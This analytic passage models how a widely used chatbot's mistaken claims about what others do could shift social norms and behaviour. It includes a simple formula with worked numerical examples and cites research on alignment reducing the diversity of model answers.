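People's mistaken beliefs about a norm usually differ, so they partly cancel out. A popular chatbot could give millions of people the same mistaken belief. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* reports that no model tested gave answers as varied as those of a human population, and that alignment reduced the variety further. If enough users act on the same claim about a norm, their behaviour could move closer to what the claim describes.

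A simple model shows how far this could go. Let *x* be the share of people who now do something, *x*₀ the share who would do it without the chatbot, and *m* the share that the chatbot claims. People form a belief by giving the claim a weight *w* and what they see around them a weight 1 − *w*. If their belief rises by one point, behaviour rises by *k* points. Behaviour then settles at

*x* = *x*₀ + (*m* − *x*₀) × *kw* ÷ (1 − *k* + *kw*).

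Suppose that half of people do something, a chatbot claims that 80% do, and people give its claim half the weight. An average effect of 0.15, at the upper end of what trials of norm messages suggest, would raise the share who do it from 50% to about 56%. If the messages in those trials had raised beliefs by 30 points, *k*, the change in behaviour per point of change in belief, would be 0.2. The chatbot's false claim would then raise the share to 53.3%, with 0.3 points of that increase coming from people seeing others change.

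With a *k* of 0.8, behaviour would rise to 70%, and 8 of the 20 extra points would come from people responding to one another. So repeating a claim to many users does not by itself turn a weak influence into a strong one. The claim comes fully true only if *k* is 1, meaning that people match what they believe others do. That is most plausible for conventions that are valuable only because others follow them, such as which app a group uses to exchange messages. It is much less plausible for vaccination or diet, where people have other reasons for what they do.

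Geber and Stahel suggest that shifts too small to detect after one exposure could add up to a change in collective norms. In the model, repeated claims could do this by increasing *w*, but people who see their neighbours behaving differently might instead learn to give the chatbot less weight. A false claim about what others approve of could mislead people for longer, because they can't see approval directly, and could lead to pluralistic ignorance.

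Chatbot claims that understate cultural differences could also make societies more alike by pulling each society's norms towards the same estimate. To detect this, researchers would need surveys from before people began relying on chatbots for information about norms. A later survey that matched a chatbot's claim would not by itself show whether the claim had been accurate from the start or had changed the norm.
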